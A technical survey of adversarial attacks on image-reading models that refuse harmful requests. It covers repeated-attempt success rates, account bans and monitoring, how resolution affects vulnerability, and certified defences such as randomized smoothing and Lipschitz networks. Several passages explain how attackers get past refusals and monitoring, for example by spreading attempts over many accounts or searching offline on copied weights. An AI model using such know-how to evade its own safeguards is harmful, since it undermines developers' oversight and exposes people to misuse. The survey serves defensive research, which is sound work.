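Faster, approximate attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest change of decision by only 2% to 5% on average, and one set of them ran in about eight hours on a single desktop computer. If an approximate attack finds a nearby picture with a different decision, that proves the original decision is fragile. If it finds none, the decision may still be fragile, and an attacker can look for pictures on which the approximate search fails.

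How much over-refusal the check causes depends on the model. The check flags every fragile decision, so a model with adversarial examples close to most harmless pictures would refuse most of them. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend the check as a supplement to robust training.

### Limiting the number of attempts

Other guarantees accept that working attacks exist and restrict how long anyone can look for them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

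1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each attempt succeeds independently with a small probability p, an attacker who makes 1/p attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At p = 0.001, a developer who wants to keep the attacker's overall chance of success to at most 1% can allow only ten attempts.

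Real attempts aren't independent and don't share a single p. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that the formula may not describe sets of requests that differ in difficulty. It can be too pessimistic for such sets. If half of all harmful requests have p = 0.002 and the other half can never succeed, the average p is 0.001, and the formula predicts that a thousand attempts per request will obtain compliance with 63% of requests. The correct figure is 43%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this kind of variation to explain why average success in repeated attacks on multimodal models rises much more slowly than it would for any single request.

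The developer also has to consider all users' attempts together. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extends the calculation to a stream of mostly harmless requests. If one request in a million is an attack and each attack succeeds with probability 0.001, a service that handles a billion requests has a 63% chance of complying with at least one attack, even if no user makes more than a few attempts.

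Account bans make the limit depend on monitoring. Suppose that monitoring catches each failed attempt with probability q and the developer bans the account at once. An attacker who keeps trying then succeeds before the ban with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, this is about 1%, no matter how many times the attacker tries. When p is much smaller than q, the result is close to p/q, so doubling the detection rate reduces it about as much as halving the model's failure rate. A developer may find doubling the detection rate much easier.

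But an attacker with 100 such accounts again has a 63% chance of at least one success. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that account-level defences assume the developer can link an attacker's activity to one stable identity, and suggests stricter identity or payment checks. An attacker here needs about 100 accounts on average, so if each new account costs $20, a success costs about $2,000, which might discourage a casual attacker but not a well-funded group.

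Bans and limits don't stop attackers from searching for a working image elsewhere. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make unlimited attempts in private, and an image prepared on one model sometimes works on another at the first try. Bans and limits also do little about harm that a developer can't recognise, because q is then close to zero.

Honest users are also more likely to be flagged the more requests they send. If monitoring wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, 63% of people who send a thousand harmless requests will be flagged at least once, which is a good reason not to ban on the first flag. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which illustrates how a company might argue that its model is safe to release, describes a developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans the account only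 if the requests continue. This is fairer than an immediate ban, but it gives attackers more attempts per account. Altered pictures like those Shi and colleagues made could also get innocent people suspended.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists further drawbacks of monitoring, including slower answers and the expense of running it. It also describes milder responses than blocking, such as having a language model rewrite an answer to remove the harmful content.

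### Testing, updating and limiting damage

A developer can also keep changing the system. According to NIST's summary, Vassilev advises developers to employ "red teams" to look constantly for new attacks, to update the guardrails against whatever the teams find, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend. This advice doesn't depend on his argument from Gödel's theorem.

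This is a policy rather than a guarantee, because it does not quantify the remaining risk. Its value depends on how far each update generalises. Blocking one known adversarial picture achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can switch to any of a vast number of near-copies. An update that teaches the filter to recognise a family of attacks lowers p for everyone who relies on that family and forces them to search for a new weakness. They may find one quickly, so the developer has to measure whether attacks are becoming harder.

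Limiting damage works better for some harms than for others. To limit the damage from an altered picture that makes an assistant send emails or delete files, the developer can restrict the assistant's permissions beforehand and restore deleted files afterwards. If the picture makes the assistant explain how to build a weapon, nobody can take the explanation back. The developer can only try to ensure that the model lacks the information needed to help, or that a single answer isn't enough to be useful.

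## Does higher input dimension itself make models easier to break?

A 64 by 64 pixel colour picture has 12,288 values, and the same picture at 400 by 400 has 480,000. Views differ on whether an attacker can succeed with a fainter change to the larger version.

To compare changes to images of different sizes, we need a measure that doesn't grow with the image. The usual choice is the mean squared error (MSE), the squared ℓ2 length of the change divided by the number of values. Its square root is the typical change per value. A change of 8/255 to every value has an MSE of about 0.001 at any resolution.

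Under the cube theorem, if the density cap U stays the same, an attacker can spread the same total ℓ2 change over more values as dimension rises. The larger picture has 39 times as many values, so the typical change per value would be about 6.25 (√39) times smaller. A pessimist therefore predicts that models become easier to break as resolution rises.

People who think a robust model can exist expect U to rise with resolution, because neighbouring pixels become more alike and real pictures fill a shrinking share of the cube of possible images. They see no reason why a fainter change should be enough to fool a model at higher resolution, since a sharper photograph of a cake is no harder to recognise. The question matters less to people who aim for weaker guarantees, because a developer can choose whichever resolution gives the best guarantee.

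### Enlarged handwritten digits

To isolate the effect of resolution, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. They proved that if an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can fool every possible classifier on a share p of the original digits, then an attacker with a budget of b × ε can do so on the same share of the enlarged ones. They also proved the converse.

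The proof turns each kind of classifier into the other. Any classifier for enlarged digits becomes a classifier for small digits if we enlarge each digit before classifying it. By assumption, a change of length ε fools this new classifier on a share p of the digits. Enlarging copies each changed value b² times, which multiplies the length of the change by b, so a change of length b × ε fools the original classifier on the same share of digits. In the other direction, a classifier for small digits becomes one for enlarged digits if we first average each block, and averaging shortens a change of length b × ε to at most ε.

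With b = 2, the picture has four times as many values and the budget doubles, so the change per value stays the same. For these pictures, then, higher dimension doesn't make the best possible classifier easier to break.

Networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the digit images grew. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the limit hadn't moved. With adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs, the budget needed to fool a given share of digits doubled from 28 to 56 pixels and again from 56 to 112, as the theorem predicts for the limit. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that these networks were close to the limit, but the doubling doesn't establish that, because the budget would also double each time if training reached only a tenth of the limit at every size.

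They then compared the 56 by 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072. Both sets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the number of values can't explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues think photographs are more complex than digits and spread more widely, which lowers U.

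That is plausible, but the two sets differ in many other ways, and complexity is hard to measure. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated how many numbers it takes to describe the variation around a typical picture. Two methods gave 13 to 15 for MNIST and 28 to 32 for CIFAR-10, but another gave 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10.

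### How concentrated real pictures are

If real pictures are concentrated in the sense of the theorems, even a small region of mistakes lies close to nearly every picture. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested this by searching for the region of mistakes that would be best for a defender. The region had to contain a fixed share of the pictures, such as 5%, and have as few other pictures as possible within ε of it.

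Nobody can search every possible region, so for ℓ∞ budgets they considered only regions of a simple form. They drew at most a few dozen boxes around dense clusters of similar pictures and counted everything outside the boxes as mistakes. They chose the boxes using one set of pictures and measured the result on another. They also proved that the best region of this form approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and pictures grow.

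A leading adversarially trained network of the time misclassified 12.70% of CIFAR-10 photographs before any attack and 52.96% under attack with a budget of 8/255. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that held 14.22% of the photographs, and only 29.21% lay inside it or within 8/255 of it. They concluded that concentration is not the only cause of vulnerability, since it can't account for the rest of the network's failures. The gap was much smaller on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. There, 8.28% of images lay in or within reach of the region they found, and the trained network misclassified 10.70% under attack. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, however, the two figures were 2.12% and 20.00%, which makes it less likely that networks trained on digits are near the limit set by concentration.

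A better search can only lower these estimates, because any region it finds is a valid example. Prescott and colleagues lowered them a great deal by using half spaces cut across directions in which the pictures vary widely. On artificial bell-curve data for which the true answer was 84.13%, their method estimated 84.18%. For every region the earlier method found, all of the data was within reach.

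| Pictures | Share in the region of mistakes | ℓ∞ budget | Share within reach, 2019 estimate | Share within reach, 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| MNIST | about 1% | 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5–6% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 5% | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

Brightness roughly illustrates why half spaces make error regions that are hard to reach. Suppose a model errs only on the brightest 5% of photographs. Raising every pixel value by 8/255 increases the average brightness by about 3% of the full range, so an attacker can reach that region only from photographs already nearly bright enough. Uniformly random pictures lack this protection because their average brightness hardly varies.

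These estimates are better evidence that concentration doesn't explain why models are easy to break than that a robust model can be trained. The hypothetical classifier is right about every picture outside its error region, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no training method that can find it. The pictures also had at most 3,072 values each, so the results don't show what happens as resolution rises.

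### The same photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the most thorough test of resolution. They started from large pictures and shrank them, so that the bigger versions had real extra detail and not just copied pixels. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

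They trained four kinds of network on each collection, with images at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Each kind had an ordinary version, an adversarially trained version, one whose input images were first JPEG-compressed and one whose input images were first denoised. They then tested all 192 models with white-box attacks.

First they measured how much of the cube each class takes up, using smaller versions of the pictures. They fitted a box around all the pictures in a class, lined up with the directions in which those pictures vary most, and wrote its volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of values in each picture. λ rose with resolution, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially with n. Between 32 and 96 pixels per side, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, these averages correspond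 to volumes of about 10^−1,067 at 32 pixels and 10^−35,000 at 96.

Some of this rise may come from the method. To fill out the boxes, the researchers made at least 30,000 flipped, rotated, cropped or otherwise altered pictures per class. At 96 pixels, n is 27,648, so each class had barely more pictures than dimensions, and a box fitted to so few points is likely to be too thin in many directions. But even the lowest average, 0.80, makes the cube theorem useless here. Its bound rises above zero only when the MSE reaches about λ/π, or 0.25, which means changing a typical value by half its range, while the attacks needed an MSE below 0.001.

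So real pictures don't meet the theorem's assumptions, and they are further from meeting them at higher resolutions. Yet the attacks became easier as resolution rose. The table shows the typical change per value, in steps out of 255, that was enough to fool the most robust model at each resolution on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

| Collection | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
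|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The necessary change, measured as MSE, fell by factors of about 15, 6 and 22. The change per value fell by factors of 3.9, 2.4 and 4.7, less than the 6.25 that the pessimist's calculation gives for a constant U. It would not have fallen at all if these models had followed the limit for enlarged digits. ResynthDB came closest to 6.25, perhaps because a model has to recognise a generator from faint traces that a slight change can hide. Judging whether a picture shows a bomb is probably more like recognising food.

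The training method mattered more than the resolution. On Food-30, fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, took an MSE 23 times as large as fooling the ordinary version at 64 pixels, and 33 times as large at 400. The adversarially trained network was harder to fool at 400 pixels than the ordinary one was at 64. JPEG compression did little to protect ResNet-50 and made the attack slightly easier at 400 pixels.

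Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured how much more distortion an attack needs to force a chosen wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. Their theorem predicts that this extra distortion becomes negligible in large pictures. At 64 pixels, targeted attacks needed between 3.5 and 3.8 times the MSE of untargeted ones, on average over the target classes. At 400 pixels, the ratio had dropped to 2.25 for VegSeed and 2.63 for Food-30, but for ResynthDB it rose from 3.46 to 3.90 after a dip in between. For the hardest target class, the ratios at 400 pixels were 3.15, 4.41 and 6.48 respectively. The absolute gap shrank in every collection, but it would shrink even if both kinds of attack became easier at the same rate. The ratios suggest that forcing a chosen answer still takes some extra distortion at this size, though not much. Attacks remained practical for every pair of starting class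 and target class.

### Why attacks get easier anyway

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of real data or the networks themselves. The averaging step from the proof about enlarged digits rules out one version of the geometric explanation. A developer with a robust classifier for 64-pixel pictures can build one for 256-pixel pictures by first averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels. Averaging never increases the MSE of a change, so fooling the combined system takes at least as large a change per value as fooling the small classifier. The best possible robustness therefore doesn't fall with resolution, apart from small differences in how one shrinks the pictures.

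However, the system loses the fine detail, which could matter for refusal when, for instance, only the small print on a bottle makes a request harmful. Geometry could still be the cause if that detail makes a model both more accurate and more fragile.

An explanation based on the networks needs no assumption about the pictures. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, begin with a single neuron that adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, developers usually give the weights random values of typical size 1/√n, so that the neuron's output has a similar spread whatever n is. If an attacker changes every value by ε in whichever direction raises the output, the effects add up to about

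ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n

Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies this by 6.25. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that many standard networks follow the same rule before training, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged. The pessimist derives the same scaling from geometry, so we can't use the rate at which attacks get easier to decide which explanation is right.

They then enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to as much as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. After ordinary training, vulnerability still grew roughly with √n, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on n until it disappeared, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. The attacks in this test changed each value by 0.08% of its range, or about 0.2/255, so the result may not hold for larger budgets like 8/255.

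With about 80,000 photographs that really were 256 pixels wide, adversarially trained networks combined accuracy and robustness better on the originals than on shrunken copies. This seems to conflict with the later results on seeds and food from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. But they had far fewer pictures, and they trained their networks on the smallest changes that caused errors rather than the most damaging change within a fixed size limit. Either difference could have left their high-resolution networks undertrained.

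Two other papers trace the problem to how training interacts with the shape of the data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies pictures that lie on a flat surface inside a much larger space. Each training step adjusts a neuron's weights by a combination of the training pictures, so it never alters the part of the weights perpendicular to the surface. That part keeps its random starting values, and an attacker can exploit it with a change that doesn't make the picture look any more like another class. The more unused directions there are, the smaller the change can be. Real pictures roughly fit this description, since 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variation.

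In this account, a developer can make the network more robust by starting with smaller weights or by penalising large ones. Haldar and colleagues argue that the starting weights stop mattering if training runs long enough, but that the unused directions still leave the network open to attack. In their model, groups of training pictures differ slightly by chance in those directions, and the network learns to rely on the differences. They conclude that adding resolution without useful detail makes a network more vulnerable. Both proofs cover only networks with two layers.

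The Food-30 results suggest that the number of values a network reads doesn't fully explain how easy it is to fool. One of the four models was the vision encoder CLIP with a small classifier on top, and it resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before reading it. The MSE needed to fool its ordinary version still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels. If the attacker altered the pictures before they were resized, as the set-up suggests, then the network's input stayed the same size while the pictures gained detail and the attacker gained freedom to make fine changes.

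### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would make two sets of 256-pixel images from the same photographs, one with real detail and one enlarged from 64-pixel versions by copying pixels. Researchers would train the same networks on each set, with ordinary training and with adversarial training that puts a fixed limit on the change to each pixel value, and compare them with networks trained on the 64-pixel versions.

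The copied pictures contain no new information, so the best possible robustness per value is the same as at 64 pixels. If the networks become easier to fool on these pictures, the cause is the networks or their training, and smaller starting weights, stronger adversarial training or an averaging layer should help. If robustness falls only on the pictures with real detail, for every kind of network and training, the data are the more likely cause. The comparison must account for accuracy, because averaging the input first always recovers the 64-pixel model's robustness along with its lower accuracy.

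Another test would use the 256-pixel networks but require the attacker to change all the pixels in each 4-by-4 block together. The networks would still take 196,608 input values, but the attacker would control only 12,288. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses a similar restriction, confining changes to part of the 150,528-dimensional input space. If the networks became as hard to fool as the 64-pixel ones, the attacker's ability to make fine changes would explain the loss of robustness. If they remained easy to fool, a shortage of training pictures would be a more likely explanation.

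The tests on enlarged digits and enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs already cover the copied half of this experiment, and both suggest that training, rather than input dimension, makes models easier to break. Nobody seems to have run both halves on the same photographs with the same adversarial training. Developers would learn from that whether a model that reads small print has to be easier to fool than one that doesn't.

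## How large a change can be certified?

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest input change that alters the model's decision, and a certified radius gives a lower limit. For photographs of ordinary size, certified radii are still far smaller than the changes allowed in most attack experiments. Several theorems explain this gap by the high dimension of the images, but they mostly concern what one method can prove.

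### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's decision with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a radius such a vote can certify. Take a picture x that comes with a fixed harmful text, and suppose the model can only refuse or answer. The procedure has four steps:

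1. Make n copies of x, and add to every colour value of every copy an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on each copy and count the refusals.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the share of all possible noisy copies that the model would refuse. This bound may be too high with a probability of at most α.
4. If p is above one half, certify the refusal within an ℓ2 radius of R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

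As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution function. The procedure uses only the model's decisions, so it works for networks of any size and design. Researchers have extended it to refusal in vision-language models.

The bound in step 3 is easy to compute if every copy gets a refusal. If the true share of refusals were q, all n copies would get a refusal with probability q^n. Setting this equal to α gives the bound p = α^(1/n). With n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, p is 0.99931 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.20, so noise of σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 3.20 = 1.60. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of copies.

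| Noisy copies, all refused | Lower bound on the share refused | Certified ℓ2 radius | Same radius as steps out of 255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 | 1.43 |

The radius shrinks if the vote is not unanimous. When the model answers 100 of the 10,000 copies, it drops to about 1.1.

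The radius certified with 10,000 copies is less than a seventh of 12.2, the ℓ2 length of an 8/255 change. Certifying a radius of 12.2 would take more than 10^130 copies that all give the same result at σ = 0.5, or, with 10,000 copies, a σ of about 3.8, nearly four times the full range of a pixel value.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same σ, n and α on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. It gets somewhat larger radii from the same votes by using the fact that only three to five classes are serious rivals for a typical picture. This does not help with refusal, which has only two outcomes and for which the simple formula is already exact.

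### Why the radius follows from the vote

The developer knows only that the model refuses at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. Many models fit that description, so the certificate has to hold for the one that is easiest to attack.

If the attacker submits x + δ, its noisy copies follow the same bell curve, now centred on x + δ. The odds that a noisy picture z came from x + δ rather than x depend only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible model answers a share 1 − p of the copies of x, and it answers those with the highest odds, because they increase in frequency by the largest factor when the attacker moves from x to x + δ. The pictures it answers are all those beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, a region called a half space.

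This reduces the problem to one dimension. The refused side of the cut contains a share p of the copies of x, so the cut is at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Once the attacker has moved a distance ‖δ‖₂ towards it, the share refused is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. In the worked example, a change of length 1 could at worst lower the share from 99.93% to 88%, and a change of length 1.6 could lower it to 50%.

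Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from p alone, because the developer's model might have exactly that flat boundary. For most real models, the certified radius is smaller than the true one.

### How much noise a model can tolerate

More noise gives a larger radius only if the model still recognises the picture. In 150,528 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 194, more than the typical distance of 130 between two photographs. Clean training pictures include nothing like these noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained their model on noisy ones. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the voting system was 67% accurate with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

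Higher resolution helps certify a larger ℓ2 radius. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 picture divides the noise's standard deviation, σ, by four, since each average combines 16 independent noise values. A model that works on 56 by 56 pictures at σ = 0.125 can therefore work on 224 by 224 pictures at σ = 0.5 if the blocks are averaged first. The certified ℓ2 radius is then four times as large, but the radius per pixel value is the same.

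At a σ of 3.8, averaging the picture in 16-by-16 blocks still leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it reduces the picture to 14 by 14 pixels. A good model might extract more than block averages do, but the small print on a bottle would almost certainly be lost.

Smoothing also adds computation. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A live system can vote with fewer copies and leave certification to offline tests. With 100 copies, a decision took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. If abstaining means refusing, a fast vote would noticeably increase over-refusal. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reviewed attempts to improve smoothing and found that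 most of them add computation.

An exception is *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a straight-line approximation of the network and certifies nearly ten times as fast. It reports certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs at an ℓ1 radius of 3 (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. An improvement this large needs careful checking, because a calculation on an approximation proves something about the original network only if it also bounds the approximation's error.

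### Why smoothing does badly for ℓ∞ budgets

The ℓp norm of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its values' sizes. As p grows, the largest value counts for more and more, and ℓ∞ is the limit. If an attacker has an ℓp budget of r with p above 2, the way to get the greatest ℓ2 length is to spread it evenly. Each of the d values then changes by r/d^(1/p), which makes the ℓ2 length r × d^(1/2 − 1/p). Gaussian smoothing certifies changes up to an ℓ2 length of R, so the ℓp radius it certifies is

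r = R / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For ℓ∞ this is R/√d, or 1.60/388 in the worked example.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that other kinds of noise don't help much. For a wide class of noise that affects each value independently, the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls at the same rate, as d to the power −(1/2 − 1/p), whenever p is above 2.

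The classifier that adds up all the pixel values shows why. With σ = 0.5 in 150,528 dimensions, independent noise changes the total by only about 194 (one standard deviation), because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. An attacker who adds 1.05/255 to every value changes it by about 620, or 3.2 standard deviations, which is enough to turn a near-unanimous vote into a tie.

The limit also applies to noise that is correlated across pixels. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every possible base model. It shows that in at least 99% of pixels, the noise's typical size must be of the order of ε√d, multiplied by a factor that depends on how clear the vote is. For ε = 8/255, ε√d is 12.2, and noise of that size swamps an image whose pixel values run from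 0 to 1.

Both theorems apply only to guarantees that hold for every base model with the same votes, including the one that adds up pixels. They don't rule out that a particular model resists changes of 8/255, or that someone could prove that it does by looking inside the model.

### Does the ℓ2 radius shrink too?

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extended these results to the ℓ2 norm, for any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. They proved, up to a negligible correction, that

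certified ℓ2 radius < (5/√d) × ρ

where ρ is the radius of a ball around the picture that contains a share p of the noisy copies.

The limit on the certified radius does not vanish in high dimension, because ρ also depends on d. The length of Gaussian noise is close to σ√d, so the two square roots cancel and the limit is about 5σ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, it is 2.6 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.5 in 150,528 dimensions. The worked example's radius of 1.60 is below both limits.

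The radius does shrink in the plot on Wu and colleagues' poster, where σ is set to 1/√d. This keeps the total length of the noise near 1 however many values there are. At 150,528 values, σ is about two-thirds of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the limit on the radius is about 0.013. A developer would need such faint noise only if models tolerated a fixed total amount of it. The averaging argument suggests that they tolerate more as resolution rises, at least when the extra pixels mostly repeat what their neighbours show. Wu and colleagues also note that training on noisy pictures eases the limits in practice.

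Measurements also show no sign that the certifiable ℓ2 radius vanishes as dimension grows. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models with Gaussian-type noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and certified them in the standard way. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, they certified 18.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 33.2% of ImageNet photographs, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and its pictures have 49 times as many values. The networks also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension. The ImageNet guarantee is much weaker per value, however, because a change of length 1 spread evenly over the image moves each value by 4.6 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.66 on ImageNet.

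### Getting more from the noise

One way to enlarge the radius is to split the picture. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide its pixels between two smaller pictures, let a separate model vote on noisy copies of each, and add the two vote shares. An attacker has to divide the change between the two halves, and the certified radius becomes

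R = (σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the lower bounds for the two halves. If both are 99.93%, the radius is 2.26 instead of 1.60.

Splitting the picture gives the same 41% gain in every dimension, so it doesn't alter how the certifiable change scales with dimension. The gain also depends on half a picture tolerating as much noise per value as the whole. Each half has only half the pixels to average out the noise, and if that lowers the tolerable σ by a factor of √2, the gain disappears. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that ordinary models don't make full use of neighbouring pixels.

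Li and colleagues take a second sample instead. Their method also measures how the model votes on copies with different noise, for example only the shorter noise vectors. If the boundary really were a flat cut 1.6 away, the model would answer some of those copies as well. When it refuses all of them, the half space is no longer a possible explanation of the votes, and the worst remaining model is harder to attack. With a suitable kind of noise and a large enough d, they proved that the ℓ2 radius is at least

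0.02 × σ × √d

provided that the model makes no mistakes at all on the shorter noise vectors. For σ = 0.5 and 150,528 values this is 3.9, or about 2.6 steps out of 255 per value. Because it grows with √d, the radius per value no longer falls as resolution rises.

No finite sample can rule out all mistakes, and Li and colleagues found that sampling error quickly suppresses the growth with dimension. With 100,000 copies, the average gain on ImageNet was 2 to 5 percentage points. For one model, certified accuracy at a radius of 2 rose from 13.7% to 18.7%. Standard Gaussian noise with the best training available at the time did as well or slightly better without the second sample.

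Varying the noise from picture to picture has not solved the problem. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník et al., 2021) showed that earlier versions of this idea lacked valid guarantees, and that in high dimensions a valid version can change its noise level only slowly from one picture to the next.

Some shortcuts produce false certificates. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies because the model is unsure about them, and the model refuses 90% of the rest. Putting 0.9 into the usual formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. But the copies that were kept and refused are only 9% of the total, and those that were kept and answered are 1%. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, proved that a certificate calculated from these two shares is always valid, and here it gives a radius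 of only 0.25. The discarded copies matter because an attacker's change can alter which copies the system keeps. In one published system with a confidence filter, Khilji and colleagues found that decisions sometimes changed inside radii calculated from the kept copies alone.

### Certificates without noise

A developer can avoid sampling by building a network whose output provably can't change quickly as its input changes. Suppose the network refuses when a score f(x) is above zero, and the score changes by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of ℓ2 distance. The refusal then holds within a radius of f(x)/L around x. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, reports that a certificate takes a single run of the model, compared with the thousands that smoothing needs. The certificate also has no failure probability.

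Finding a small L that is provably correct is hard. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid L, but usually one much larger than necessary. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5 give an L of about 58, though the network as a whole may never stretch any distance that much.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network from operations that never stretch distances, such as rotations and sideways shifts, so L is 1 by design. Most earlier networks of this kind had fewer than about 100 million weights. *LipNeXt* scales to two billion and raises certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 14.2% to 22.4%. This is the best result for such networks, but smoothing had certified more photographs at that radius seven years earlier.

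| Share of ImageNet photographs classified correctly and certified | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | – | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Double sampling, Li and colleagues (2022) | – | 52.4% | 39.3% | 22.6% | 10.4% |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues (2026) | 41.2% | – | 22.4% | – | – |

Each row combines results from models tuned to different radii, so no single model achieves the whole row. The table also understates what smoothing can do. Xia and colleagues credit a further substantial advance to a later method, which uses an image-generating model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it.

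A radius of 0.14, spread evenly over a whole photograph, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a step on a 255-step scale. Training for even these radii also lowered the models' accuracy on unaltered photographs a good deal. LipNeXt classified 41.0% of them correctly when Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 1, and 57.0% when they trained it for 0.14.

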